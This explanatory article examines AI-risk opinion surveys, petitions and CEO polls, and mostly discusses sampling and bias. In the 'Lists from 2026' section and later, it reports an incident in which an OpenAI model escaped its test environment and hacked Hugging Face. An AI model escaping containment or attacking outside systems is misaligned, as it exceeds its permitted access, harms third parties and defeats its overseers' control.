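# Opinion surveys on artificial intelligence: celebrities, executives, the public and researchers as respondents

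## What an opinion survey can and cannot establish

Opinion surveys on artificial intelligence (AI) ask people how fast they think AI will advance, what good or harm they expect from it, and what governments should do about it. Academics, polling firms, think tanks and government agencies have run hundreds over the past decade or so. Most go to ordinary adults, but some go to company executives, AI researchers, or people with a good forecasting record. Some include a question about existential risk, the risk that AI causes human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of humanity's control over its future. Answers to that question used to interest few people outside the field, but they reached millions in September 2026 amid the reaction to a resignation post by a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026).

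Two of the best-known results appear to contradict each other. In June 2023, Egan reported for CNN (*42% of CEOs say AI could destroy humanity*) that 42% of the chief executives who answered a poll at a Yale event thought AI had the potential to destroy humanity in five to ten years. Later that year, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, 2024) asked AI researchers for the probability that future AI advances cause human extinction or something similarly bad. The median answer, the middle one when all answers are ranked by size, was 5%.

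The figures of 42% for executives and 5% for researchers probably don't mean that executives are eight times as worried, because the first is a share of people and the second is a probability. Someone who puts the chance at 5% can consistently agree that AI has the "potential" to destroy humanity. Depending on the wording, between 38% and 51% of the researchers gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction, so most of the gap disappears when they are also counted as a share of people. This doesn't show that the two groups agree, since the questions differed in wording and time span. To interpret either number, a reader also needs to know who the respondents were and how the organisers found them.

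### What a poll can be evidence of

People use polls about AI as evidence of whether AI is likely to kill everyone or of other facts about AI itself, of what some group believes, and of political support for action. These uses call for different respondents.

A survey answer is evidence about AI only to the extent that the respondent would have answered differently if the facts were different. Most film stars, and voters who have read two articles about chatbots, would probably say much the same thing whether the true risk was 1% or 50%. A perfectly drawn sample of ten thousand such people would measure their opinion to within about a percentage point, but the size of the risk would be as uncertain as before. One well-informed respondent could provide better evidence about the risk. Such people can still provide evidence about things they observe directly, such as what AI has done to their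 own jobs. Dreksler, Law and colleagues (2025), in *What Does the Public Think About AI?*, consider surveys especially valuable for tracking effects on people and society that are hard to measure in other ways.

A survey can show what a group believes, whether or not the group is right, if the members who answer resemble those who don't. Researchers' beliefs are worth knowing even if they turn out to be false, because they can influence what researchers work on and whom they work for. Researchers who think the technology they build is dangerous may also accept rules they would oppose if they thought it was safe.

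Voters are the relevant people to survey about political support, and a voter who wants AI development to slow down counts at the ballot box whether or not she can define a neural network. A celebrity's signature is weaker evidence of political support. It shows that a famous person will publicly back a cause, which may draw attention and allies, but not how many voters agree. Even a good poll of voters is a limited guide to politics, because, as Dreksler and colleagues warn, a person's support or opposition is a poor guide to how much that attitude will affect what they do.

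Most misuse of these polls comes from treating evidence of what people believe as evidence that the belief is true. For example, a writer may cite researchers' beliefs about the danger of AI and conclude that AI is that dangerous, without explaining why those beliefs should be accurate.

### Samples, and the people who don't answer

Pollsters want to describe a whole group, called the population, such as all American adults or everyone who does AI research. They rarely have a complete list of the population, so they work from a list they can get, called the sampling frame. Grace and colleagues used a list of people who had published in 2022 at any of five large AI conferences or in one journal, which left out engineers who build AI products but never publish.

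In a probability sample, every member of the population has a known, non-zero chance of selection. The calculation of a margin of error depends on this, as Groves and Couper explain in *Designing Surveys Acknowledging Nonresponse*. An opt-in panel, by contrast, is a pool of volunteers who answer online surveys, usually for small payments, and nobody knows what chance a given citizen had of being in it. Probability samples are expensive, and rare in this field. Of the 112 studies of public opinion on AI that Dreksler and colleagues could classify, 18% used one, 39% used online samples with some correction to make them more representative, and 43% used online samples with no correction. Published accounts don't always give readers enough detail to check such things. In *Surveys Considered Harmful?*, Tahaei, Wilkinson and colleagues (2024) reviewed 44 papers with public surveys on AI and found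 them inconsistent in what they disclosed.

The usual correction is weighting, which means counting some respondents more than others. If women make up half of a population but only a third of the respondents, the pollster counts each woman's answer 1.5 times and each man's 0.75 times. This corrects the result only if the women who answered think like the women who didn't. Pollsters can weight by sex, age and education because census offices publish those figures. They can't weight by how much people worry about AI, because the census doesn't measure it, and that worry may well determine who replies.

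The response rate is the share of those invited who answer. A low rate does no harm by itself. The harm, non-response bias, comes when those who answer differ in opinion from those who don't, and a short formula gives its size:

bias = (1 − response rate) × (mean of respondents − mean of non-respondents)

The average over everyone invited equals the response rate times the respondents' average, plus the non-response rate times the non-respondents' average. Subtracting this from the respondents' average gives the error from non-response, which equals the non-response rate times the difference between the two groups' averages.

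Grace and colleagues had a response rate of 15%. Suppose, for illustration, that the researchers who answered put the risk of extinction 10 percentage points higher on average than those who ignored the email would have. The mean among those who answered would then be 0.85 × 10 = 8.5 points higher than the mean for everyone invited. Those who answered the extinction question gave a mean of 16.2%, so the mean for everyone invited would be 7.7%. A survey ten times as large with the same response rate would be wrong by the same 8.5 points. A larger sample reduces only the chance error that comes from drawing one set of people and not another, and with 1,321 answers to this question, that error is already only about 1.2 points either way.

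Nobody knows the real gap between respondents and nonrespondents. It could be zero or in the opposite direction. Grace and colleagues kept their invitation vague to avoid attracting people with strong views, and they found no signs of response bias that would change the results much. Researchers have found large gaps in other surveys. The US National Academies cite a health survey with an extra test involving eye photographs. People who skipped the test were 59% more likely to report fair or poor health than those who took part in the main survey.

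Groves and Couper use an example about clothing spending to show that the response rate alone is a poor guide to a survey's quality. Respondents report spending an average of $201 a quarter. If 60% of the sample answers and the rest spend $228, the survey is off by $10.80. If 95% answers and the rest spend $501, it is off by $15, despite the higher response rate. If 60% answers and the rest spend $501, it is off by $120.

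The best-known failure of this sort is the *Literary Digest* poll of 1936. The *Digest*, an American weekly magazine, mailed about 10 million straw ballots before the presidential election and got nearly 2.4 million back, a response rate of 24%. It forecast that the Republican, Alf Landon, would beat President Franklin Roosevelt by 54% to 41%. Roosevelt won with 61%. Textbooks usually blame the sampling frame, because the magazine took most of its names from telephone books and car registrations, and in the Depression people with telephones and cars were rich and Republican.

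Lusinchi (2012), in *“President” Landon and the 1936 Literary Digest Poll*, tested this explanation against a May 1937 Gallup poll in which interviewers asked people how they had voted, whether they had received a *Digest* ballot and whether they had returned it. After weighting the poll to match known totals, Lusinchi found that 54% of people with a telephone or a car had backed Roosevelt. Differences in who replied caused more of the *Digest*'s error. Counting only the two main candidates, Roosevelt had 42.9% among people who returned the ballot and an estimated 60.9% among the 76.2% who didn't. The formula gives a nonresponse error of 0.762 × (42.9 − 60.9) = −13.7 points. The *Digest* understated Roosevelt's share by 19.6 points in all, which leaves 5.9 for the mailing list. Nearly a third of Landon's supporters returned their ballots, compared with a fifth of Roosevelt's. Lusinchi's explanation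 is that people who hated the New Deal, Roosevelt's economic programme, were eager to say so.

The split is less precise than its decimal places imply, because Gallup's sample was not a probability sample and Lusinchi had to estimate the non-respondents' votes. The political scientist Peverill Squire, who used the same Gallup data in 1988 without weighting it, attributed about 11 points of the error to the list and 7 to non-response. Squire and Lusinchi both found that the *Digest* would have predicted the right winner if everyone on its list had replied.

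Self-selection is a more severe form of the same problem. Some polls have no invitation list, so respondents choose themselves, often because they care about the subject. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) records an average estimate of 50.5% among respondents at a public event on AI risk at Harvard, on a question adapted from the one that gave 16.2% among researchers. Wording and the two years between the surveys may explain part of that difference, but the respondents' choice to spend an evening on the subject surely explains a good deal of it.

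### Wording and averages

A framing effect is a change in answers caused by the wording or response format rather than the substance of the question. Grace and colleagues cite an extreme case from a 2023 study by Karger and others, in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by a factor of almost a million depending on how the researchers asked. The low estimates came when the form included example odds of rare events. People whose answers change that much are unlikely to have had a number in mind beforehand. Researchers may be steadier because they have more practice with probabilities, but framing affects their answers too.

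Headlines can mislead even when the survey question was sound. Dreksler and colleagues cite a survey by the UK's Office for National Statistics in which 43% of British adults thought AI's risks and benefits were about equal, 28% saw more risk than benefit, and 14% saw more benefit than risk. A headline saying that pessimists outnumber optimists two to one would leave out the largest group.

The mean and median of the same answers can differ widely. Suppose nine people put the risk of extinction at 0, 1, 1, 2, 5, 10, 15, 30 and 80%. The median is 5%, but the few high answers pull the mean up to 16%. If the most worried person moves from 80% to 99%, the mean rises to 18% and the median doesn't change. The real answers are lopsided in the same way, with a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2% from the same 1,321 researchers. A campaigner can quote one and a sceptic the other, and both will be accurate.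 The median describes the researcher in the middle, regardless of how high the highest answers are, while the mean includes those answers in full and so lets a small minority move it a long way. The non-response formula applies to means. Medians also shift when the people who answer are unrepresentative, but no such simple formula describes by how much.

### Which experts

Asking experts is a reasonable way to get evidence about AI itself, but several kinds of expertise are relevant, and the same person may not have them all. Some people know how to build AI systems, some know the arguments for and against AI risk, and some are good at forecasting. Others know how companies, armies and governments adopt new technology, which depends on budgets, law and habit as much as on what the technology can do. Grace and colleagues describe their respondents as experts in AI research who may lack forecasting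 skill and knowledge of non-technical factors, and they note that specialists in many subjects have forecast poorly.

Skill at building AI doesn't seem to guarantee knowledge of the arguments about its risks. For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) emailed 1,090 people, mostly authors at a big machine-learning conference, and got 111 replies. All the respondents knew something about machine-learning algorithms, yet 63% had at most heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that advanced AI systems would tend to pursue the same sub-goals, such as self-preservation, whatever their final goals. The abstract's figure, that only 21% had heard of the term, is inconsistent with the paper's own table. The safety researchers in the sample knew the risk vocabulary better than the other respondents and the harder machine learning slightly worse, but there were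 only about ten of them, most from one fellowship programme.

Field also found that the least worried respondents were the least familiar with such concepts, and suggested better teaching as the remedy. But the causation could run the other way, since people who find an idea implausible seldom learn its vocabulary. Few people who dismiss astrology, for example, can say what a trine is.

Alvin Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, lists five things a layperson can use to choose between experts who disagree: the arguments each side gives, how many other experts agree, credentials, interests and biases, and track record. He does not list settling the question oneself, and even *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, which argues for dropping Goldman's problem altogether, agrees that people without the training are unlikely to manage it. A survey figure covers only part of Goldman's list.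 It shows how many people with some credential agree but leaves out their arguments, so a reader cannot see whether one side has answers to the other's objections, which Goldman regards as a fair but imperfect sign of who knows more.

Counting heads is also weaker evidence than it looks. Write X and Y for two experts' believing some claim H. How much their agreement should move a listener depends on how much likelier it is if H is true than if H is false:

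P(X and Y | H) / P(X and Y | not H) = [P(X | H) / P(X | not H)] × [P(Y | X and H) / P(Y | X and not H)]

If the second expert would follow the first equally often whether H was true or false, the last bracket equals 1 and the second opinion adds no evidence. If an expert is twice as likely to believe a claim when it is true as when it is false, that expert's belief doubles a listener's odds that the claim is true. Ten such experts who believe it independently multiply the odds by 1,024, but if nine of them only repeat the first, the odds just double.

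*When experts disagree* (2006), a reply to Goldman, denies that the principle holds in general and objects to an assumption in the formal argument. The reply has some merit, since a follower who is good at choosing whom to follow does add information. But a thousand researchers who read the same few papers and the same news do not provide a thousand independent pieces of evidence. This lack of independence is clearer in language models. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, asked 241 models the same extinction question that researchers had been asked. The median answer was 10%, and the answers varied far less than the researchers' did. Models that learned from much the same text would be expected to agree, so their agreement is weak evidence.

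Respondents' interests also matter. Goldman cites a study of research on new cancer drugs in which 38% of the reports sponsored by non-profits reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. Most AI researchers earn their living from AI and most safety researchers earn theirs from studying its dangers, so neither group's interests clearly make it more trustworthy than the other.

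Goldman thinks track record may be the layperson's best source of evidence, because anybody may be able to check later a claim that only an expert can judge today. Few people can work out whether there will be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on a given day in 2130, but anyone there on that day can see whether it happens. Laypeople can score forecasts about what AI will be able to do by a stated year in the same way. But nobody would be left to score a forecast of human extinction that came true, and while extinction hasn't happened, a person who said 5% and a person who said 50% can both claim to have been right. Scoring can at most show who has been good at the nearer questions, and we can only guess how far that skill carries over to forecasting extinction.

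## Celebrity signatures: the 2025 Statement on Superintelligence

On October 22, 2025, the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that campaigns against the dangers of AI, published its one-sentence *Statement on Superintelligence* with a list of signers. The signers call for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until scientists broadly agree that people can build it safely and keep it under control, and until there is also "strong public buy-in". A preamble describes superintelligence as AI that can significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks.

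More than 700 people had signed by the launch, according to AFP's *Celebrities, AI giants urge end to superintelligence quest* (2025). The institute's announcement, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), named the best-known signers, including Prince Harry and Meghan Markle, the actors Stephen Fry and Joseph Gordon-Levitt, the rapper will.i.am, the former Irish president Mary Robinson and five Nobel laureates. Steve Bannon, a former aide to Donald Trump, and Susan Rice, who was Barack Obama's national security adviser, both signed, as did Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, three of the most prominent scientists in AI.

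Anyone could then add their name online. The count reached almost 65,000 by the end of October, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Over 65,000 Sign to Ban the Development of Superintelligence*, and 134,015 in a later list of the institute's open letters. The institute confirms email addresses, filters out duplicates and has staff review the names, so most of the signers are probably real people.

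### Why a list of signatures isn't a survey

Unlike a poll, a petition shows how many people agreed but not how many were asked. The organisers' list of their first 700 names would look the same whether they had approached 1,000 prominent people and 70% had been willing to sign, or approached 10,000 and only 7% had.

The list of signatories doesn't show how many people declined to sign, though the organisers may know. It omits scientists who read the statement and thought it foolish, as well as those who never heard of it. It also omits some people who agree with the statement but whose employers would object, or who never sign petitions. The list therefore gives only the minimum number of people willing to endorse the statement publicly, and readers can't tell from it whether they are most of a profession or one in a thousand of its members.

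People can also sign for reasons that conflict. If scientists agreed that superintelligence was safe and the public approved, Bengio, whom Hardin quotes on how to "safely advance toward superintelligence", could support building it. Johnnie Moore, an evangelical leader who called it immoral and "completely unnecessary", would presumably still object. Russell denied that the proposal was "a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense". Gordon-Levitt complained about AI that grooms children and serves advertisements, which systems far short of superintelligence can do. A pollster could ask each of them separately about a permanent ban, a temporary one and stricter safety rules, whereas a petition only lets them sign or decline a single text.

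Organisers leave out this detail on purpose. *Making legible that many experts think we are not on track*, an appeal to experts on the forum LessWrong, explains that the text omits nuances in signers' views so that the general public can understand it.

An earlier letter from the same institute shows that people sometimes sign statements they don't fully agree with. In March 2023 the institute called for a six-month pause in training AI systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. For *Why They're Worried*, Struckman and Kupiec (2023) emailed 143 of the early signatories and got contributions from 37. Almost none had much hope of a six-month pause when they signed, and a large majority did not foresee the apocalyptic outcomes that parts of the letter describe. The computer scientist Moshe Vardi "disagreed with almost every line", and another signer hadn't read it all. Most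 wanted to get the attention of AI developers, regulators or the public, and thought the letter was close enough to their own views to sign. The 37 are a small, self-selected group, so we can't infer from them how common these views were among the 50,000 people who eventually signed.

Finding out what share of a group agrees with a statement requires surveying a sample of that group, because a list of supporters doesn't show how many people disagree or why. Researchers surveyed the public about the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, a 2023 open letter which declares that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, like pandemics and nuclear war. Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* reports that 59% of the public agreed and 26% disagreed. Among those who disagreed, 36% said that other priorities were more important,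 and climate change came up often.

A list of signatures is good evidence against the claim that nobody of a certain kind holds a view. Hinton won a Nobel Prize and helped to invent modern AI, so his signature alone disproves the claim that no serious AI scientist wants a prohibition. The institute's stated aim is similar. It wants to make widely known that a growing number of experts and public figures oppose a rush to superintelligence. But a rising signature count is weak evidence that opposition is growing, because people who change their minds rarely ask to have their names removed, so the count almost never falls.

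### The poll that came with the statement

The institute also released a poll of 2,000 American adults, which, unlike the list of signatures, gives the share of respondents who held each view. Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) reports the method and results. The firm interviewed people online between September 29 and October 5, 2025, reaching them by text message and through a panel, and weighted the sample to match the national population. It describes all the respondents as randomly selected and gives a margin of error of 2.2 percentage points. The true error could be a good deal larger, because people drawn at random from a panel aren't a random sample of the country, and the firm's account of its method gives no response rate.

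Respondents read a description of "superhuman AI" before they answered questions about it. They read that Meta and OpenAI intended to build it, that many researchers thought the step from expert-level to superhuman AI could take months or even weeks, and that proponents expected enormous benefits while critics warned of extreme risks. The description is fairly balanced, but people who have just read it are no longer quite typical of the American public, most of whom have probably read nothing like it.

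Asked how superhuman AI should be developed, 30% of respondents said never and 34% said only after confirmation that it can be controlled and made safe, according to Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope's AI advisor call for superintelligence ban*, whose publisher receives money from the institute. The blogger thezvi, in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, described the combined 64% as agreement with the statement. That is a reasonable guess, since many people who never want superintelligence would presumably sign a temporary ban. But neither answer mentions public buy-in, and nearly half of the 64% wanted something stricter than the signers had asked for.

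Max Tegmark, the institute's president, went further and said that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". The figure seems to include everyone except the 5% who wanted superhuman AI as quickly as possible. That includes 16% whose position Bryson Gillette classed as ambiguous, about 4% who fell into none of its groups, and about 11% who would let companies develop such AI through normal business processes. The 11% may well not want a race, but they should not be grouped with people who want a ban.

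The Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) also reports that 73% supported slow, heavily regulated development. However, respondents could support several approaches at once, so agreeing with one did not require them to reject the others. Among people who work in AI or machine learning, heavily regulated development was the most popular approach, yet 52% supported unrestricted development, so some must have supported both. Another question may have confused people. It asked how good a reason various risks were for not developing superhuman AI, and 23% rated the potential extinction of humanity as a bad reason. Some of them may have thought extinction too unlikely to count, while others may have meant only that extinction is bad.

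The institute had a position to promote, as poll sponsors often do. But only 16% of respondents were content to see superhuman AI developed under current conditions, and the gap between 16% and 64% is probably too wide for the poll's flaws to reverse. The poll is decent evidence that more Americans are wary of superhuman AI than keen on it, which the statement's 134,015 signatures could not have shown.

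### Famous names and researchers, 2014–2015

People were already arguing about whose opinions on AI risk should count a decade before the statement. In 2014 and early 2015, the physicist Stephen Hawking and the businessmen Elon Musk and Bill Gates became the best-known people warning about AI risk. Musk called AI probably our biggest existential threat in October 2014, and Hawking told the BBC that December that full artificial intelligence could end the human race. In January 2015, Gates wrote on Reddit that he was concerned about superintelligence. None of the three did AI research, and critics answered that AI researchers were not worried. Andrew Ng, then chief scientist of the Chinese search company Baidu, compared fear of killer robots to worrying about overpopulation on Mars.

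The blogger Scott Alexander replied in May 2015 with *AI Researchers on AI Risk*, which listed and quoted researchers who had voiced concern. They included Russell, who co-wrote the standard AI textbook, Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, and Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning. About a dozen names were enough to prove the critics wrong if they meant that no serious researcher worried. But the list was little help in judging whether only a few did, because Alexander had gone looking for worried researchers. Someone looking for unworried ones could have compiled a list at least as impressive.

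The Future of Life Institute had also collected researchers' signatures for a January 2015 open letter that Hawking and Musk signed. The letter asked for research on how to keep AI beneficial, which people could support without fearing extinction. Measuring how common that fear was required surveying a defined group of researchers. Oren Etzioni, a computer scientist who thought the alarm was overblown, did this in 2016.

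### Lists from 2026

The people who signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) were much better placed to observe AI than Hawking or Gates. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They included Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. Huxiu, a Chinese business site, reported in *OpenAI、Anthropic超1100名员工联名，要求AI刹车* (2026) that the week before, an OpenAI model had escaped from a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

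The AI company employees who signed see new models before the public does. If progress inside the companies had stalled, fewer of them would probably have signed a text warning that AI may soon automate AI research. Their signatures are therefore some evidence about the pace of research, but weaker evidence about how dangerous the results will be, because the employees can't observe systems that don't exist yet.

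The employees' possible gains are harder to work out. Many presumably own shares in their employers, which a slowdown could make less valuable. But rules that bind everyone might protect today's leading companies from their rivals. Huxiu mentions academics and practitioners who suspected leading firms of trying to change the rules through regulation after losing ground. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, attacked the thinking behind the petition, though Meta's chief scientist had signed it. OpenAI and Anthropic soon endorsed it, so their staff needed little courage to sign, and a few may have felt they ought to.

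Unlike for most petitions, the share of eligible people who signed this one could be calculated, using the number of employees on the companies' payrolls. That share could be far below the share who agreed. The signers also asked for less than some headlines implied, such as Euronews' *The people building AI now want governments to slow down* (2026). The signers wanted governments to develop the means of slowing down, in case the world needs them.

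Online creators have much less first-hand knowledge of AI. Team Human's *Keep Humans in Control of AI* more or less concedes this by calling for a global slowdown "alongside a chorus of experts". The campaign advertises creators with a combined total of over 300 million subscribers, among them the engineer Mark Rober with 83.1 million and the science channel Kurzgesagt with 25.6 million. Nobody knows how many different people that is, because anyone who follows several of the channels is counted more than once, and subscribers don't necessarily share a creator's politics. The creators also signed for different reasons. Lindsay Nikole signed to protect the environment, Jenny Hoyos to fight misinformation, and the owner of the channel Joseph's Machines because of the Hugging Face hack.

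Creators are more independent of AI companies than the companies' employees are, but they have interests too, since AI-generated videos compete with theirs. One of the campaign's complaints is that artists have to compete with copies of themselves. The names of ordinary signers may be more useful, because a member of Congress has reason to care about 5,000 constituents who sign. The sign-up form asks for a postcode so that the campaign can send each signature to the signer's representative, and the Center for AI Safety plans to deliver the signatures to lawmakers in Washington and Brussels.

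These signature lists aren't independent. Team Human cites both the Statement on Superintelligence and Pacing the Frontier as support. Someone who signs because a thousand insiders did adds political pressure but almost no new evidence about AI.

### Whether the messenger changes opinion

Campaigners who recruit celebrities seem to assume that a warning persuades more people when someone famous delivers it. No published experiment seems to have randomly assigned people to hear the same warning about AI from either a celebrity or someone else, so the evidence has to come from related cases.

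The cleanest of these is Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, which randomly assigned 2,142 Americans to one of five groups. Four groups read a short text that was either positive or negative about AI's environmental impact and came from either a scientist or a news outlet. The fifth read nothing. Everyone then rated AI's impact on the environment from −100 to 100. The negative text lowered the rating by 28.4 points when it came from a scientist and by 30.4 when it came from a news outlet. The positive text raised it by 20.4 and 20.7 points respectively. The choice of messenger therefore changed the effect by 2 points at most. Among the other outcomes, the messenger mattered only for how much people wanted an AI-enabled fridge, and with so many comparisons that result could easily be luck.

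*Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025) found much the same with 1,601 people. Everyone assigned to a given policy read the same argument for it, which the researchers attributed to an expert AI model, a human policy expert or nobody. The label did not affect how much people's support changed. Neither experiment settles whether a celebrity's name would affect persuasion, because scientists, journalists and policy experts are all fairly respectable sources and do not have fans as celebrities do.

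*Paper Summary* describes ten surveys from 2023, each of 50 American or Dutch adults. Participants answered questions about human extinction, watched or read one media item about AI, and answered again. The items included warnings from Musk, in a video with "LAST WARNING" in its title, and from Hawking, in a CNN video about him. Depending on the item, between 26% and 64% of participants showed greater awareness of the risk afterwards, and participants' estimates of the chance of extinction rose by an average of 6.8% (presumably percentage points). With 50 people per item, chance alone can shift a share of 40% by about 14 points either way. The items also differed in both content and messenger, so the surveys cannot separate the effects of the two. Participants could also guess from an alarming item what answer the researchers hoped for.

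A follow-up, *AI X-risk in the News*, suggests that trusted outlets raise concern more. After an item from *The Economist*, median concern rose by over 2.5 points on a ten-point scale. This finding has the same weakness, since a more trusted outlet may have published a better article. Field used a similar design with AI experts, who read randomly assigned passages by Russell, the computer scientist Bill Joy or others. Because the passages differed as well as the authors, that design couldn't isolate the effect of Russell's name either.

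Focus groups from the summer of 2026 offer limited evidence on whether warnings from well-known executives persuade people. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes two rounds in which liberal and conservative Americans used dials to rate a message as they heard it. The first message cited warnings from Musk, Amodei and OpenAI's Sam Altman as a reason to worry about catastrophe. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives didn't. For the second round, Engagious replaced the three men with the story of the Hugging Face hack, and it reports a sizeable persuasive effect but gives no figures. Most participants hadn't heard of the hack, and many were horrified. Engagious also changed other parts of the message, for instance dropping the argument that AI makes people dumber, so the hack may not explain the whole effect.

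Outside AI, the record of celebrity endorsements is poor. Grow Progress, a message-testing company, reported its own experiment from the 2024 US presidential campaign in *Celebrity Political Endorsements*. It randomly showed people one of nine celebrity endorsements or a placebo. Five of the six celebrities who backed Kamala Harris had no measurable effect on how favourably people saw her, and the sixth, Beyoncé, made opinion of her worse. The Beyoncé result may be a fluke, because six tests of endorsements with no effect will produce at least one false positive about a quarter of the time at the usual 5% threshold. Celebrity endorsements of COVID-19 precautions didn't do much better in the US.

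A campaign's choice of topic seems to matter more than its choice of speaker. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and found that existential risk was the weakest theme in every demographic group, while jobs and children were the strongest.

### What famous names are good for

The better argument for celebrity signatures is that they draw attention to a statement, which can't persuade people who never hear about it. AFP put the word "Celebrities" first in its headline, and Semafor's *New petition calls for ban on AI "superintelligence"* (2025) ran with photographs of Prince Harry, will.i.am and Bannon. Seven hundred computer scientists probably wouldn't have got the same coverage. The mix of signers also has some value as evidence. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #65* calls them the broadest group ever to sign an open letter about AI safety,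 and a politician who sees Bannon and Rice on the same list learns that the position isn't confined to one party. Most celebrities also have no stake in AI companies, so critics can't easily suspect Stephen Fry, as they can Amodei, of wanting regulation that would hamper rivals.

Famous signatories can also draw attention away from better-informed ones. A reader who saw only the photographs in Semafor might never learn that Hinton and Bengio had signed too, and could fairly question what Prince Harry knows about machine learning. Hawking and Gates faced the same objection in 2015. Polarising names also put some people off, and Bannon and Prince Harry may each repel about as many people as they attract.

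ScienceBlog's *Americans Trust AI Scientists Less Than Climate Experts* reports surveys from 2023 to 2025 in which Americans trusted AI scientists less than climate scientists or scientists in general, mainly because they feared unintended consequences. Campaigners might cite this distrust in reply, but that fear is a reason to distrust people who build AI and may not be a reason to distrust those who warn about it. When Bryson Gillette asked whom people trusted for guidance on AI safety, university AI researchers were among the most trusted, though one respondent in five trusted nobody.

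The 2023 pause letter had Musk's signature and enormous coverage, but AI companies did not pause. Most of the signers who spoke to Struckman and Kupiec had expected this and had signed to draw attention to the issue.

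## Chief executives and invited specialists: the Yale CEO Summit poll of 2023 and its successors

In June 2023, three months after the pause letter, Jeffrey Sonnenfeld, a management professor at Yale, polled chief executives at an online summit held by his Chief Executive Leadership Institute. Unlike the petition organisers, he counted those who disagreed as well as those who agreed. Egan reported the results for CNN, and other outlets mostly rewrote that account.

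The 119 chief executives who answered included Doug McMillon of Walmart, James Quincey of Coca-Cola, the heads of the IT companies Xerox and Zoom, and others from pharmaceuticals, media and manufacturing. Of these, 34% said AI could destroy humanity in ten years and 8% said it could do so in five. The remaining 58% said this could never happen and that they were "not worried". The well-known figure of 42% combines the first two groups and represents 50 people, of whom nine or ten chose five years. If five people had answered differently, the total could have been 38% or 46%.

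If Egan describes the options accurately, there was no suitable answer for an executive who thought AI might destroy humanity in thirty years, or for one who thought extinction possible but too unlikely to worry about. Some of these people probably chose "never" and others may have chosen "ten years", so neither the 42% nor the 58% has a very clear meaning.

Sonnenfeld also asked whether the potential catastrophe from AI was overstated, and 42% said yes and 58% no. These answers don't fit well with the earlier ones, because the 58% who said that AI could never destroy humanity should presumably all have said yes. If everyone answered both questions, at least 16% of the executives, about 19 people, said both that AI could never destroy humanity and that the danger was not overstated.

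Perhaps these executives took "catastrophe" to include mass unemployment or widespread disinformation, or chose "never" because it came with "not worried", which was what they meant. The two results would match exactly if the labels on one had been swapped, though nothing in the coverage suggests this. A journalist could accurately have written either "58% of CEOs say AI could never destroy humanity" or "58% of CEOs say AI catastrophe not overstated" from the same poll.

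The executives agreed more about the benefits, and 87% said that the opportunity from AI was not overstated. So at least 29% of them, about 35 people, thought both that AI could destroy humanity and that its opportunity was not overstated. Gizmodo's *42% of CEOs Think AI Will Destroy Humanity* treated it as odd to ask chief executives about extinction when they "have the power to decide if that happens". That may be true of the people who run a few AI companies. But if Coca-Cola gave up AI, the odds of extinction would barely change, so its chief executive could consistently buy AI and fear it.

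### Why the poll has no margin of error

For a random sample of 119 people, the usual 95% margin of error on a result of 42% is

1.96 × √(0.42 × 0.58 / 119) = 0.089

or about nine points either way, which would put the true figure somewhere between 33% and 51%. Sonnenfeld's sample wasn't random, so this margin doesn't apply, and no other margin does either. Taylor (2023), in *Almost half of CEOs fear A.I. could destroy humanity*, describes the summit as invitation-only. The coverage doesn't give the number of people Yale invited or the number who attended without answering, so nobody can work out a response rate.

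Even if everyone at the summit answered, making 42% exactly right for that group, the figure would still be a poor guide to what other chief executives thought. People who accept an invitation from Yale to discuss public questions may follow the news about AI more closely than those who decline, or just have more time. It isn't obvious whether these differences would raise or lower the figure.

The timing may also have affected the answers. A few weeks earlier, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Geoffrey Hinton and executives from Google and Microsoft had signed the Center for AI Safety's statement on the risk of extinction from AI. Some of the 119 were probably repeating what they had just read. A poll in January might have found fewer worried executives, even if the technology had not changed in between.

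Chief Executive's *At CEO Forum In Washington, Little Support For Trump Economic Policies* describes a later gathering of Sonnenfeld's as off the record and its polls as informal and anonymous. Anonymity has an advantage, since the head of a listed company might hesitate to tell shareholders that a product the company is buying could end the human race. But readers can't match the famous names in the coverage to answers, so they can't tell whether McMillon was one of the 50 or one of the 69.

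### What chief executives know

Chief executives know a good deal about how their own companies use AI. They approve the budgets and decide how many people to hire. Sonnenfeld and Tian (2024) report that executives at the 2024 summit talked mostly about such matters, and that some of the most tangible uses of AI were in traditional industries.

Larger surveys of executives ask about the same matters. The accounting firm PwC polled 4,454 chief executives in 95 countries and territories in late 2025, and BusinessWorld's *For CEOs this 2026* (2026) reports that only 12% said AI had both cut costs and raised revenue. In BCG's *AI Radar 2026* (2026), the consultancy's survey of 2,360 respondents, 94% of organisations planned to keep investing in AI even if it didn't pay off that year. Lichtenberg's *KPMG's CEO on why AI safety isn't another Y2K* (2026) reports on another survey, in which 53% of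 chief executives planned staff reductions in some areas and 86% were redesigning jobs. Firms that sell advice on AI have an interest in such results, and their samples may be no more random than Yale's, but the respondents were at least describing things they could see or decide for themselves.

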